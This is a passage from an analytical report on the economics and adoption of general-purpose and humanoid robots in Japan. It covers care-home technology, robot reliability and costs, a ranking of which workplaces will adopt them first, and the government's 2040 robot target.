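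Staff reluctance does not seem to be the main obstacle. Of the providers with no technology, 8 percent mentioned resistance to using it, far fewer than mentioned cost, training or upkeep. Of the homes that explained sensor monitoring to residents and their families, 97 percent said that people had generally agreed to it. A machine that lifts or washes a person may meet more resistance than one that monitors a bed.

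Monitoring systems are the most likely to save time, because their sensors stay in place and staff don't have to fetch them. Of the providers that use them, 70 percent said staff could tell how a resident was without entering the room, and 67 percent of owners said the systems had made work more efficient. At night, about 40 percent now plan visits around each resident's condition, and 36 percent make fewer regular rounds.

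The savings have limits. Regular rounds continue in 78 percent of these homes for residents who need night visits, usually every two or three hours. A quarter of the homes have not changed their rounds, mostly because they judged that residents' conditions did not allow it. Alerts can also add work, and 21 percent of providers said responding to them had increased the number of visits. One facility with a sensor on every bed told the ministry's interviewers that it had bought cameras to let staff look before walking to the room, because some residents triggered so many alerts.

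Overtime records suggest a small gain. In the ministry's data, staff worked 3.96 hours of overtime a month at providers on the upper supplement, which must monitor every resident, and 4.78 hours at those on the lower rate, a difference of about 50 minutes per worker. The sensors may not have caused all of it, because well-run homes may have both more sensors and less overtime.

### What a more capable robot would change

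A robot that could move between rooms, set itself up and return to its charger would spare staff the work that made them abandon Hug. It could also handle more kinds of residents and tasks. Providers often stop using mobility, monitoring and bathing devices because the residents who needed them have left. A robot that helped one resident walk in the morning and carried laundry in the afternoon would be idle less often, so each hour of its work would cost less.

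If such a robot saved many hours of work, fixed prices would no longer be much of an obstacle, because the home would keep the savings. Low pay would still limit how much a home could afford to spend on the robot. The staffing rule would matter only after a home had replaced many workers, and the government would then have to decide whether a robot could count towards the staffing minimum.

The robot would also have to be safe without constant supervision. Among providers with bathing equipment, 44 percent said staff still had to watch or help, and 19 percent were uneasy about having only one worker present. If a worker has to stand beside a robot whenever it touches a resident, the home saves little labour, however skilled the robot is.

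Care providers would still have to reorganise work around a more skilled robot. About 40 percent of providers with monitoring or transfer aids said they struggled to train someone to lead the necessary changes, and many could not get all their staff to attend training. Staff might need less training to use a robot that understood spoken instructions, but someone would still have to decide which residents it could help and who should respond when it failed. Small homes have fewer people to spare for this work.

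Current subsidies would also cover a smaller share of the price of an expensive machine. Chiba pays three quarters of the price of an ordinary hoist, but its limit of 1 million yen would cover only a fifth of a robot that costs 5 million yen. Buying the robot would not increase a care home's productivity supplement, since the home can claim the full amount with sensors, headsets and software. Unless the government changes what it pays for, a home that buys a general-purpose robot will have to recover most of the cost from the work the robot does.

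## What can general-purpose robots do today, and when are they cheaper than a worker?

General-purpose robots can carry boxes, sort parcels and load machines, usually more slowly than a person and with someone nearby to help. The humanoid with the best-documented prices would have to match a worker's speed for two shifts a day to compete on cost with Japanese factory workers. A 5-million-yen robot could compete at about a quarter of human speed in a factory and a little under half in a nursing home, if it worked safely and needed little supervision.

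### What the machines can and cannot do

In April 2026 the industry ministry assessed how well robots move and handle objects. Wheeled robots are common on flat floors, such as those in factories, but have trouble planning routes outdoors. Legged robots struggle to plan routes and to walk steadily, even in simple surroundings. AI-controlled arms can do only simple tasks, and are slower and less precise than programmed arms.

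The ministry will therefore concentrate until about 2030 on robots that patrol buildings or lift, carry and arrange objects, in jobs that don't require speed or fine movement. After that, it hopes robots will do what it calls finger work, such as pinching, kneading and fitting parts together, where objects vary and the robot has to judge how to handle each one. On this timetable, robots could deliver clean sheets to a resident's room fairly soon, but dressing the resident would come later.

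Newer results mostly fit this assessment. The table shows figures that robot makers have published.

| Task and robot | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placing fabric for sewing (Aitu) | Factory trials in China | 20–30% of a worker's efficiency |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts (PIABOT G2) | Factory line in China | As little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 for a worker |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | Livestream from the maker's headquarters | Over 30,000 parcels in about 24 hours |
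| Moving plastic crates (Agility's Digit) | Paid work in a US warehouse | About 98% accuracy while on task |
| Tidying, folding towels, making beds (Figure) | Trials in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of tasks completed |

Aitu's chief executive gave the 30 percent figure in Tide News's *Humanoid Robots Enter Factories at 30 Percent of Workers' Efficiency?* (2026). At a trade fair, the robot took 10 seconds just to bring a piece of fabric to the table. It also needs a different hand for each kind of task. BMW's head of logistics said in August that the humanoids at its South Carolina plant were also slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

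Robots can match or beat people at tasks that hardly vary. At its best time, the G2 would finish 40 percent more parts an hour than a worker, based on figures in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Figure's robots, taking turns at the conveyor, sorted about one parcel every three seconds, based on the total in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. The ministry's assessment of robots' speed is therefore already too harsh for some repetitive jobs.

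Unfamiliar places remain much harder for robots. Figure counted a home trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, as Salvador explains in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Adding the company's data on human behaviour to the model's training raised the success rate from 9 to 56 percent. At that rate, a care worker would still have to finish or redo almost half the tasks.

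### How long a robot can work alone

A success rate that sounds high can still mean frequent interruptions. A robot that does one task a minute and succeeds 98 percent of the time fails more than once an hour. At 99.9 percent, it fails about once in 17 hours. If the robot can't correct its own mistakes, a worker has to stay close at the 98 percent rate but could look after many robots at 99.9 percent.

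*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a robot-control model, describes a test that measures this directly. The robot repeats a task for a fixed period, typically an hour. The researchers record how much work it completes and how often someone has to step in because the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator stopped it. Buyers need both numbers, but makers rarely publish them for robots in paid work.

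Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the targets for the company's first job at BMW, loading three sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. Each cycle could take at most 84 seconds, more than 99 percent of cycles had to succeed, and nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles, so a 99 percent success rate still allows four failed cycles. The target of zero interventions is much stricter unless the robot can fix those failures itself.

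A short trial can't show that a robot is reliable enough to work unsupervised. PIABOT reports that the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is consistent with a true average rate of one error every three hours.

Batteries also limit working time. The current Digit runs for up to four hours on a charge, according to MHL News' *Humanoid Warehouse Robot*. Its successor, Digit v5, is meant to work 20 hours a day with fast charging. In August 2026, Agility planned to send early units to customers in December, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. By November, the company had moved early access to the first half of 2027.

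### Paid work, trials and remote help

The founder of the Chinese company LinkerBot estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are doing actual work and buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites this estimate and a forecast by an analyst at the bank HSBC, who expects China to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. She attributes half of the demand to factories, 30 percent to government and private programmes, and 20 percent to exhibitions and demonstrations.

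The clearest case of paid work is a warehouse in Georgia, where Agility's humanoid robot Digit lifts plastic crates from mobile robots onto conveyors. The logistics company GXO began a pilot there in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO confirms that Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates. If the work took one year of 250 eight-hour days, that is about 50 crates an hour. Agility lists three robots at the site, so each may have moved fewer than 20 an hour. The flow of orders may have limited this pace, and neither company has published an hourly rate.

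GXO has three years' experience with humanoids, but its chief executive says the company has not yet earned a return on them and expects one in a couple of years. GXO still plans to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027. It has also signed a letter of intent with another maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 robots over four years.

Agility's other deployments are small. Schaeffler, a car parts maker, says it has three Digits in its US plants, while Agility's slides show eight. Toyota's Canadian factory contracted for seven after a pilot. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, roughly equal to 22 robots working 3,000 hours each in a year. These hours show that a legged robot can do useful work on a warehouse floor, which goes beyond the ministry's assessment. But Agility does not publish how often its robots fall or need help.

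Agility Robotics had sales of only $1.8 million in 2025 and $174,362 in the first half of 2026. The investor Sankar shows in *Agility Robotics* (2026) that nearly two thirds of the 2025 revenue came from parties with ties to the company, including one of Agility's investors, which bought five robots. Agility also reports $300 million in orders for its Digit v5 robot, but they all come from a single related customer that will take 1,000 robots only if Agility meets certain milestones.

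BMW calls its first project with Figure a pilot, although the robots worked on a real production line. They helped build more than 30,000 cars in 11 months, according to The Robot Report. An online summary, *Figure Humanoid*, gives the total as 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts a cycle, that averages 150 seconds a cycle, well above the 84-second target, though the average may include time spent waiting for cars. Ten-hour weekday shifts for 11 months would have come to more than 2,300 hours, so the robots can't have worked full time throughout.

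Figure's newer robots now sort parts into the order the assembly line needs. This is harder because the parts may have shifted or turned in their containers, and the robot has to reach, step and keep its balance at the same time, as Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains. BMW did not disclose the number of robots, their speed or the contract terms, according to Humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics*.

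Chinese companies have announced much larger numbers. The carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology ordered 2,000. But when a reporter from Tide News visited a Zeekr car factory, its humanoids were back in the laboratory for adjustment after training on site. Manufacturers declined several other requests for a visit, most often for the same reason. Aitu's general manager expects companies to test robots on single production steps from 2026 to 2028, and to combine several tasks on a larger scale only between 2028 and 2030.

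Operating hours also don't show how much people helped remotely. A robot that a worker steers remotely all day can move a job to another town or keep someone out of a dangerous place, but the job still takes as many hours of labour as before, or more if the robot is slow. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for robot fleets, describes a more promising arrangement in which robots do known tasks and human operators deal only with exceptions.

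Whether this saves labour depends on how many robots each operator can handle. A robot at 30 percent of human speed does in an hour what a person does in 18 minutes. If one operator looks after three such robots, each uses 20 minutes of the operator's time per hour, so the company needs more labour than it did without them. With ten robots, each uses 6 minutes, for a net saving of 12 minutes per robot.

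### Safety around people

A factory can fence off a dangerous robot but a nursing home can't, and international standards reflect this difference. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, including unfenced arms, which must slow down or stop when someone approaches, or move gently enough that a collision would not injure anyone. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which may need to touch people to do their job, such as helping someone stand.

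Japan's version of the care-robot standard is JIS B 8445. In its roadmap for security robots, the industry ministry notes that requiring certification under this standard would raise the price of each robot and force makers to certify each new version. This would especially burden makers of general-purpose robots, who expect to improve them through frequent software updates. In January 2026 the ministry was still considering what technical requirements and certification system to adopt for robots that work alongside people.

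Legs also make a robot harder to stop safely. A fixed arm can usually stop safely when it loses power, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and could fall on someone nearby. Digit's safety features include a Category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the robot has come to a controlled halt. When Agility upgraded Digit in 2025, there were safety standards for stationary robots but none for mobile robots that have to balance, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A wide wheeled base avoids most of this problem, which is a strong argument for wheels in buildings with lifts and level floors.

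In November 2025, Digit became the first humanoid robot to pass a safety audit at a working site, a US warehouse, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. A laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency carried out the audit. It covered moving crates, so it does not show that Digit could safely touch a frail person.

The AI models that control such robots contribute little to safety so far. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) rates 324 models against requirements for industrial use. Almost half could handle several tasks, but only four met the requirement that a person can interrupt them in real time, and none met the requirement for awareness of people in the workspace. A maker can add separate sensors that stop the robot when someone comes near, which works for carrying crates but not for turning a resident in bed, because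 the robot has to keep working while it touches a person.

### What a robot costs to buy and run

Unitree's R1 humanoid sells for $5,900, or about 900,000 yen at the industry ministry's rate of 150 yen to the dollar, while Digit v5 costs about $200,000, or 30 million yen. The hardware can therefore be cheap, but the R1's low price doesn't show that it could do thousands of hours of paid work a year.

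A company that buys a Digit v5 also pays about $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to a company filing cited in Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). Agility expects the robot to last five years, which brings the total cost to $400,000, twice the purchase price. Customers can instead rent one for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or $535,000 over five years.

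These prices could fall a lot. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, and Agility hopes to cut this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Building 1,000 in a year would mean making about 100 times as many Digit v5s as the company had built by November 2026. Cheaper components also reduce costs for all makers, and the industry ministry cites cases in which the price of cameras and laser sensors halved in four years.

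Integration may not become cheaper as quickly. An integrator has to choose or design a hand for each object and fit it to the arm. According to the ministry, some in the industry believe AI has cut the time needed to teach a robot a task from weeks to minutes. But someone still has to connect the robot to lifts, doors and conveyors, and Xinhua reports that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards raises the cost of this work.

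### The cost of an hour of work

To compare a robot with a worker, an employer needs the cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the amount of work that a person does in an hour:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (*K*/*L* + *U* + *S*) / (*H* × *V*)

*K* is the cost of buying and installing the robot, *L* is its life in years, *U* is the yearly cost of upkeep, software and insurance, and *S* is the yearly cost of supervision. *H* is the hours the robot runs in a year. *V* is its speed relative to a person's, counting only work it completes properly.

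The example below assumes a robot price of 5 million yen, a little above the 4.5 million yen that Agility eventually hopes to spend on parts for each robot. The robot runs 12 hours a day for 250 days a year, or 3,000 hours a year.

| Item | Yearly cost (yen) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | Five-year life, as Agility assumes |
| Installation | 100,000 | 10% of the price, as for Digit v5 |
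| Servicing and software | 375,000 | 7.5% of the price a year, Agility's own cost for Digit v5 |
| Insurance | 100,000 | Assumed to be 2% of the price |
| Supervision | 450,000 | Assumed 3 minutes per running hour, at 3,000 yen an hour |
| Total | 2,025,000 | |

The next table shows the cost of a human-equivalent hour for this robot and for a Digit v5 bought at the current price. The Digit figures leave out supervision and insurance. In the 5,000-hour column, they also assume that Digit reaches its target of 20 hours a day and works 250 days a year.

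| Speed relative to a person | 5-million-yen robot, 3,000 hours | Digit v5, 3,000 hours | Digit v5, 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,250 yen | 13,300 yen | 8,000 yen |
| 50% | 1,350 yen | 8,000 yen | 4,800 yen |
| 100% | 675 yen | 4,000 yen | 2,400 yen |

If labour costs 1,500 yen an hour in care and 3,000 yen in a factory, as assumed earlier, the cheaper robot breaks even at 45 percent of human speed in a nursing home and 23 percent in a factory. With bonuses and social insurance, full-time care staff can cost well over 1,500 yen an hour. At 2,250 yen, the robot would break even at 30 percent of human speed.

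A Digit v5 working at human speed would cost no more than the factory worker only if it ran about 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. It would cost more than a care worker paid 1,500 yen an hour even if it ran 20 hours a day. Sankar calculates that a rented Digit in the United States costs the same as warehouse labour at about 330 hours a month, assuming it works as fast as a person. At half that speed it would have to run 660 hours a month, or 22 hours every day, and at 30 percent it would need more hours than a month contains.

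Speed matters more than the purchase price. If the 5-million-yen robot cost half as much, and insurance fell in proportion, a robot working at 30 percent of human speed would cost about 1,640 yen for the work a person does in an hour. If it were twice as fast at the original price, the same work would cost 1,125 yen. A faster robot spreads every cost over more work, including the cost of supervision, which a lower purchase price doesn't reduce.

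Several of the inputs may be too favourable. If the robot lasted three years instead of five, the cost at 30 percent speed would rise from 2,250 to about 3,060 yen. This could easily happen, since newer models may make a robot obsolete before it wears out, and Agility reduced the book value of its equipment, mostly robots in use, by $2.8 million in 2025. If the buyer paid for software and maintenance at Agility's rate of 18 percent of the price a year, the cost would be about 2,830 yen. Supervision matters most. If a worker had to stand beside the robot the whole time, an hour of its work would cost 11,750 yen, almost four times as much as having a person do the job.

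Aitu estimates that its robot pays for itself in about 18 months. This is possible at 20 to 30 percent of a worker's efficiency if the robot is cheap. Running two shifts at 30 percent, the robot would do 60 percent of one worker's job. To pay for itself in 18 months, it would have to cost no more than 90 percent of that worker's yearly pay, even with no spending on upkeep or supervision. The estimate therefore depends on a low price, long hours or faster work than the company reported in June.

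A robot that is cheaper than a worker may still be a poor purchase if a simpler machine can do the same job. Ben Armstrong, who runs an industrial research centre at MIT, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and a nursing home can buy an ordinary lifting aid for about 570,000 yen. A general-purpose robot is the better purchase only where no single task would keep a simpler machine busy.

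## Which Japanese workplaces will get general-purpose robots first?

Large factories and warehouses will probably be the first Japanese workplaces to use general-purpose robots in large numbers. Shops, small factories and building sites should follow. Care homes may start using robots to carry meals and clean rooms at about the same time or a little later, but robots that lift and wash residents are likely to come last.

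### A rule for ranking workplaces

The ranking sorts workplaces first by whether a robot can do the work at all, because even a severe labour shortage doesn't lead to automation if no suitable machine exists. When American strawberry growers lost their Mexican workers, for example, they had no machine to replace them.

Four other conditions affect how much an employer gains from a robot that works:

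- The robot does the work of the people who are missing. A haulage firm short of drivers gains little from a robot that stacks boxes.
- The site is large, so the employer can spread the cost of installation and training over more work.
- The employer can sell more or change its prices, so lower costs bring in extra business.
- The employer has few other people to hire. American factories automated less in cities with plenty of low-skilled workers.

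The table gives scores for six sectors, with care split in two. A score of 2 means the condition clearly holds, 1 that it partly holds and 0 that it hardly holds. The scores are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could set many of them a point higher or lower.

| Workplace | Can robots do the work? | Is it the missing workers' job? | Are sites large? | Can sales or prices change? | Is it hard to hire people instead? | Total of last four |
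|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large factories | 2: level floors, repeated loading and carrying | 2: production workers are scarce | 2: many similar jobs on one site | 2: lower prices can raise sales | 0: good pay attracts staff, also from abroad | 6 |
| Warehouses | 2: crates and pallets vary little | 2: most of the work is lifting and carrying | 1: some huge sites, many small operators | 2: can take on more orders | 1: heavy work, but open to part-timers | 6 |
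| Small factories with small batches | 1: parts and tasks keep changing | 2: production workers are scarce | 0: work for only a few robots | 1: large customers hold prices down | 1: can recruit abroad, but pay is lower | 4 |
| Retail | 1: drinks are easy, mixed shelves are not | 1: shops also lack cashiers | 1: small shops, but chains can repeat one set-up | 1: free prices, limited local demand | 1: students and older people take part-time jobs | 4 |
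| Construction | 1: carrying is feasible, but sites change daily | 1: skilled trades are scarce, and robots can only assist them | 0: most specialist firms are tiny | 1: can take on more projects, at prices agreed in advance | 2: the workforce is shrinking | 4 |
| Care: carrying, cleaning, patrol | 1: level floors, but frail people nearby | 1: only part of a care worker's shift | 1: about 62 residents in the main type of home | 0: fixed prices and full beds | 1: many vacancies, but homes recruit abroad | 3 |
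| Care: lifting and washing people | 0: not yet safe without staff | 2: a central part of the job | 1: as above | 0: as above | 1: as above | 4 |

The scores are too rough to separate large factories from warehouses, or to rank small factories, shops and building sites. Carrying and cleaning in care homes score below the last three only because of fixed prices, and without that column all four would have 3 points. Fixed prices are a weaker obstacle for a robot that clearly saves labour, so low pay is the better reason to expect care homes to wait longer. To cost less than a worker, a 5-million-yen robot would have to work almost twice as fast in a care home as in a factory.

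The table also leaves out competition from simpler machines. In a large factory, programmed arms and conveyors already do most tasks that repeat often enough to justify buying the equipment. General-purpose robots would do the work between those automated steps, such as fetching parts, loading machines and moving boxes. In care homes, bed sensors already do much of what a patrolling robot would do at night, and they cost far less.

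### The government's order

In March 2026 a committee of government ministries published the *AI Robotics Implementation Roadmap by Field*, which it revised in May. In the roadmap, robots patrol and move objects before about 2030 and do fine handwork after that. It so far covers 16 of the 18 fields in the government's strategy, with health care and food to follow.

For the years before 2030, the strategy's summary identifies eight tasks that many fields share: indoor inspection, outdoor inspection, indoor transport, outdoor transport, cleaning, loading and stacking goods, handling objects, and a group that combines welding, painting and machining. The plan is to solve problems first in fields where companies have already begun using such robots, then adapt the robots for other fields. Robots that carry goods inside factories and warehouses should be ready within a year or two. Care homes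 would get similar robots later, once the machines are safe enough around frail people.

The table shows the fields for which the roadmap sets a number of robots.

| Field | Before about 2030 | After about 2030 | Target for 2030 | Target for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing in small batches | Carrying parts, loading machines, welding, painting | Assembly, changing over equipment, packing | 160,000 | 2,210,000 |
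| Logistics | Carrying, stacking pallets, loading lorries, picking whole cases | Picking many kinds of single items, packing | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Retail | Stocking shelves, cleaning floors, cooking | Serving at the till, cleaning equipment | 70,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Construction and civil engineering | Surveying, carrying, cleaning, marking out floors | Structural, exterior and interior work | 30,000 | 620,000 |
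| Security | Patrol, entry control, watching car parks | Under review | 7,000 | 190,000 |
| Care | Recording care data, serving meals, cleaning rooms | Lifting, bathing, toileting, feeding | None | 700,000 |

These numbers are goals, and the ministries calculated them assuming they would have all the policy resources they need. The numbers also cover more than general-purpose robots. The roadmap's examples include drones and self-driving construction machines, so a target of 30,000 robots in construction doesn't mean 30,000 humanoids.

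The roadmap's entry on manufacturing covers only factories that make many products in small batches, and most of the problems it describes are those of small suppliers. Their customers demand low prices, high quality and fast delivery. For each new product, they have to change tools and adjust the fixtures that hold the parts. A factory that buys a robot may also have to rearrange its production line, and few people know how to program and maintain the equipment. In a June 2025 presentation, the industry ministry also listed inflexible robots and the firms' own lack of know-how as obstacles. It wants local governments, banks and system integrators to form regional networks to help these firms.

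The roadmap gives these small factories the highest target of any field, while the ranking puts them behind large factories and warehouses. This is partly because the two measure different things. Japan has so many small factories that they could have the most robots in total even if each adopts late. Mass production has no entry in the roadmap, presumably because conventional industrial robots already serve it. But meeting the 2030 target would require small suppliers to adopt robots early, and the evidence on cost and size gives little reason to expect that unless robots become much easier to install.

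Care is the only field with a 2040 target but no 2030 target. Even the early tasks are difficult. To serve a meal, a robot has to find its way around furniture, use the lift and put the dishes on the resident's table, which the roadmap says requires finger movements. To clean a room properly, it has to move the bed, because there is almost no gap underneath. It also has to detect whether the resident is in the room or asleep. Recording care data is easier, but that depends more on cameras and software than on a robot with arms.

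Robots that lift and wash people will come after 2030. The roadmap calls for robots that can turn a resident safely, change an incontinence pad with dignity and work in a hot, wet bathroom. Japan has paid for research on robots that touch people, including AIREC, which is designed to move gently around patients and use a variety of tools. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Progress Report* covers AIREC only to fiscal 2022, when it was still a research project.

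Safety law requires employers to put a fence or similar barrier around industrial robots that exceed 80 watts and could endanger workers. The roadmap lists this rule as an obstacle in care, retail and construction as well as in factories. An expert panel is working out what the rules for autonomous machines should cover.

Security patrol is among the easiest tasks for a robot, but other conditions for adoption are missing, and the target for 2030 is only 7,000 robots. Most security firms are small, and concerns about economic security push them towards expensive Japanese-made robots. They usually rent robots by the month, while subsidies mostly cover purchases. On public roads, the rules may require a person to operate the robot remotely, which removes much of the saving.

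The ranking and the roadmap both put warehouses early and lifting people late. A Cabinet Office paper likewise lists manufacturing and logistics as early commercial uses for humanoids sold to businesses. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the ranking and the ministries' choices both start from feasibility and so would tend to be similar. The ministries chose their fields partly by how mature the technology is, how complex the tasks are and how much failure a workplace can tolerate.

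Government purchases could change the order. Under the policy package that accompanies the strategy, public bodies are to be steady early buyers of robots for disaster response, construction and defence. A ministry that orders robots for roadworks doesn't need them to be cheaper than workers, so civil engineering could get robots before shops and small factories do.

### What companies are trying in 2026

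Hospitals have attracted some of the most visible trials. Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) shows a trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya in which a wheeled humanoid called the D1 carried dishes on a tray. Zeals, the start-up behind the D1, had earlier tested a walking robot, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, for three days in March at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. According to Zeals (2026), the tests covered walking, avoiding obstacles, guiding people by voice and making deliveries. Caixin's *AI Startup Gives Chinese Robots a Lesson in Japanese Hospitality* (2026) explains that Zeals uses Chinese robots because development in Japan lags behind. Zeals itself chooses the robots' tasks and designs their movements.

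The telecommunications company KDDI has the largest plan. News On Japan's *KDDI Plans 1,000 AI Robots to Tackle Labor Shortages by 2030* reports that KDDI will invest 30 billion yen, assemble 300 specialists and supply more than 1,000 robots by fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031. In a demonstration, a humanoid walked to a shelf, recognised a packet of biscuits and picked it up.

CP AI Robotics, a company that operates mainly in Thailand, is targeting convenience stores. It showed its C1 humanoid in Tokyo in October and hopes to begin full deployment in Japanese stores as early as 2027, according to News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores*. The company expects each store to have one or more robots working beside people, and doesn't want stores without staff. It thinks the robots could help on the night shift, for example.

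The Tokyo start-up Donut Robotics first intended its cinnamon 1 humanoid for simple, repetitive factory work and later for construction, according to Tokyo Updates' *A Japanese Robotics Startup Looks Ahead to the Humanoid Age*. But in October 2026 it announced an alliance with Charm Care, a listed company that runs private homes for older people. Charm Care is buying 300 million yen of Donut's shares, and the two companies have been experimenting together since July, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

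| Project | What the robot does | Robots | Who pays | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeals D1, Nagoya hospital | Carries dishes | At least 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zeals with Unitree G1, Tsukuba hospital | Guides people, makes deliveries | 1 | Unclear | Zeals calls the trial a success |
| KDDI, shops, warehouses and factories | Is meant to stock shelves, pack and handle goods | Over 1,000 planned | KDDI funds development | Demonstration only |
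| CP AI Robotics C1, convenience stores | Stocks shelves, bags goods, talks to customers | 1 or more per store planned | Unclear | Demonstration only |
| Donut Robotics, factories | Is meant to do simple, repetitive tasks | Unclear | Unclear | Still a plan |
| Donut Robotics and Charm Care, elder care | Is meant to assist care staff | Unclear | Charm Care invests in the maker | Unclear |

It is unclear whether any of these trials measured how much staff time the robots saved. Without that figure, a trial shows that an organisation is interested in a robot, but not that it will buy more.

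KDDI's plan fits the ranking best, since it covers retail, logistics and manufacturing but not care. KDDI intends to supply 1,000 robots, but customers have yet to order them. They would make up about 0.3 percent of the roadmap's target of 310,000 robots in those three fields by 2030.

The hospital trials fit the ranking less well, because hospitals also have frail people and regulated prices. But the robots do the tasks that the ranking puts first, carrying things and showing people the way, and they don't lift patients. Hospitals are also larger than care homes and already use simpler machines for carrying. Toyota's own hospital introduced 24 transport robots for a ward that opened in 2023, according to Toyota's *Bring Potaro to Medical Sites as Soon as Possible!*. Keio University Hospital has used a Kawasaki delivery robot since April 2025, according to Keio University's *Launch of a Partner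 Robot to Work Alongside Healthcare Professionals* (2025). A humanoid that only carries trays has to compete with these machines, so it will need to do other useful work to justify having arms.

Some humanoids do no physical work. On 31 August, Osaka Metro began testing one at Umeda Station that gives passengers directions and tourist information, according to News On Japan's *Osaka Metro Trials Humanoid Robot*. A screen could do much the same, so such trials provide little evidence of where robots will replace manual labour.

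Charm Care's investment is the strongest evidence against the ranking, because a care company is putting its own money into a robot maker. Private care homes have more freedom than the special nursing homes that most of the research covers. They can charge residents for rooms, meals and extra services, and some can apply for the lower staffing minimum introduced in 2024. If humanoids do enter care early, private homes are a likely place for them to start. But the investment is in shares rather than robots, and it could pay off even if the robots end up in factories.

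### Doesn't the worst shortage come first?

Care has far more vacancies per applicant than the average job. But this shortage will not get it robots first unless they can do tasks such as washing someone. Without a suitable machine, care homes leave beds empty, recruit abroad or ask more of their staff.

Robots can help relieve the shortage of care workers without touching residents. If they carry meals and clean rooms, care workers have more time for everything else. But the gain from slow robots is small. A robot that works 12 hours a day at 30 percent of human speed does 3.6 hours of a person's work. If it needs 3 minutes of supervision for each hour it runs, the care home gains 3 hours a day after subtracting the time spent supervising.

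Special nursing homes that are short of staff lack 5.5 workers on average, or about 220 hours of work a week if all were full-time. Replacing those hours would take ten or eleven such robots. Together, the robots would need to take over about 38 hours of carrying and cleaning every day, or about 37 minutes per resident in a home of 62. Few homes are likely to have care workers doing that much work that a robot could manage. One or two robots could still be useful, particularly if they became faster.

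The 2017 nursing-home study is also inconclusive. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* presents it as evidence that robots improve staff retention, but most of the robots in the study were monitoring systems, so the result may not apply to humanoids.

The objection is stronger as an argument about what the government should do. The government could pay more for robots in care than in warehouses, on the ground that a delay in helping a resident matters more than a delayed parcel. If fee supplements covered general-purpose robots as they now cover sensors, care homes could get robots for carrying and cleaning as early as shops and small factories do. They would still have to wait for robots that can safely lift and wash residents.

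### What would prove the ranking wrong?

Repeat orders are a much better test of adoption than announcements or trials, since a start-up can lend a robot to a hospital for publicity. An employer that has used a robot for a year and then pays for more has probably found it worthwhile. Orders should be compared per thousand workers, because a large sector will buy more robots even if it adopts them slowly. Heavily subsidised orders should be counted separately.

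The ranking would be wrong about care if, by 2030, care homes without unusually generous subsidies were placing more repeat orders for robots per thousand workers than warehouses were. It would be wrong about the order of tasks if robots were bathing residents in ordinary homes, with no worker in the room, while factories still couldn't use them for packing or simple assembly.

A workshop with 20 employees might adopt general-purpose robots sooner than a car plant if a worker could teach a robot a new job in a few minutes and the firm could rent it by the month. The car plant has to fit robots into a complex production line. If orders from small workshops grew early, ahead of those from large factories, that would show that installation costs no longer matter much.

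The assumption that workplaces with easier hiring will adopt fewer robots is the most likely to be wrong, because it is based on evidence from American cities around 1990. If the Japanese care homes that recruit most abroad also buy the most general-purpose robots, foreign workers and robots may complement each other, or well-run homes may do both. Either way, ease of hiring would be a poor guide to where robots are adopted.

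Testing these predictions requires better records than companies now publish. For security robots, the roadmap proposes public benchmarks for how often a person has to step in, how many incidents the robot detects and how many false alarms it raises. The same figures for warehouses, shops and care homes would show whether a robot had replaced human work or only shifted it to the person monitoring the robot.

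## How fast will they spread, and is ten million by 2040 plausible?

Japan will probably have far fewer than ten million AI robots in 2040. Roughly one million fits the evidence better. To reach ten million, robots would have to become much cheaper and need very little supervision, and Japanese employers would have to be buying more than 100,000 a year by about 2030.

### What the target covers

A committee of ministries adopted the AI Robotics Strategy on 26 March 2026 and amended it on 27 May. The amended text sets a goal of introducing around ten million AI robots in Japan by 2040. The March overview of the strategy gave no number. The government announced the revision on 30 June, when industry minister Ryosei Akazawa told reporters that the plan now also covered restaurants, food manufacturing and medicine, according to AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots*. These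 additions brought the number of fields to 18.

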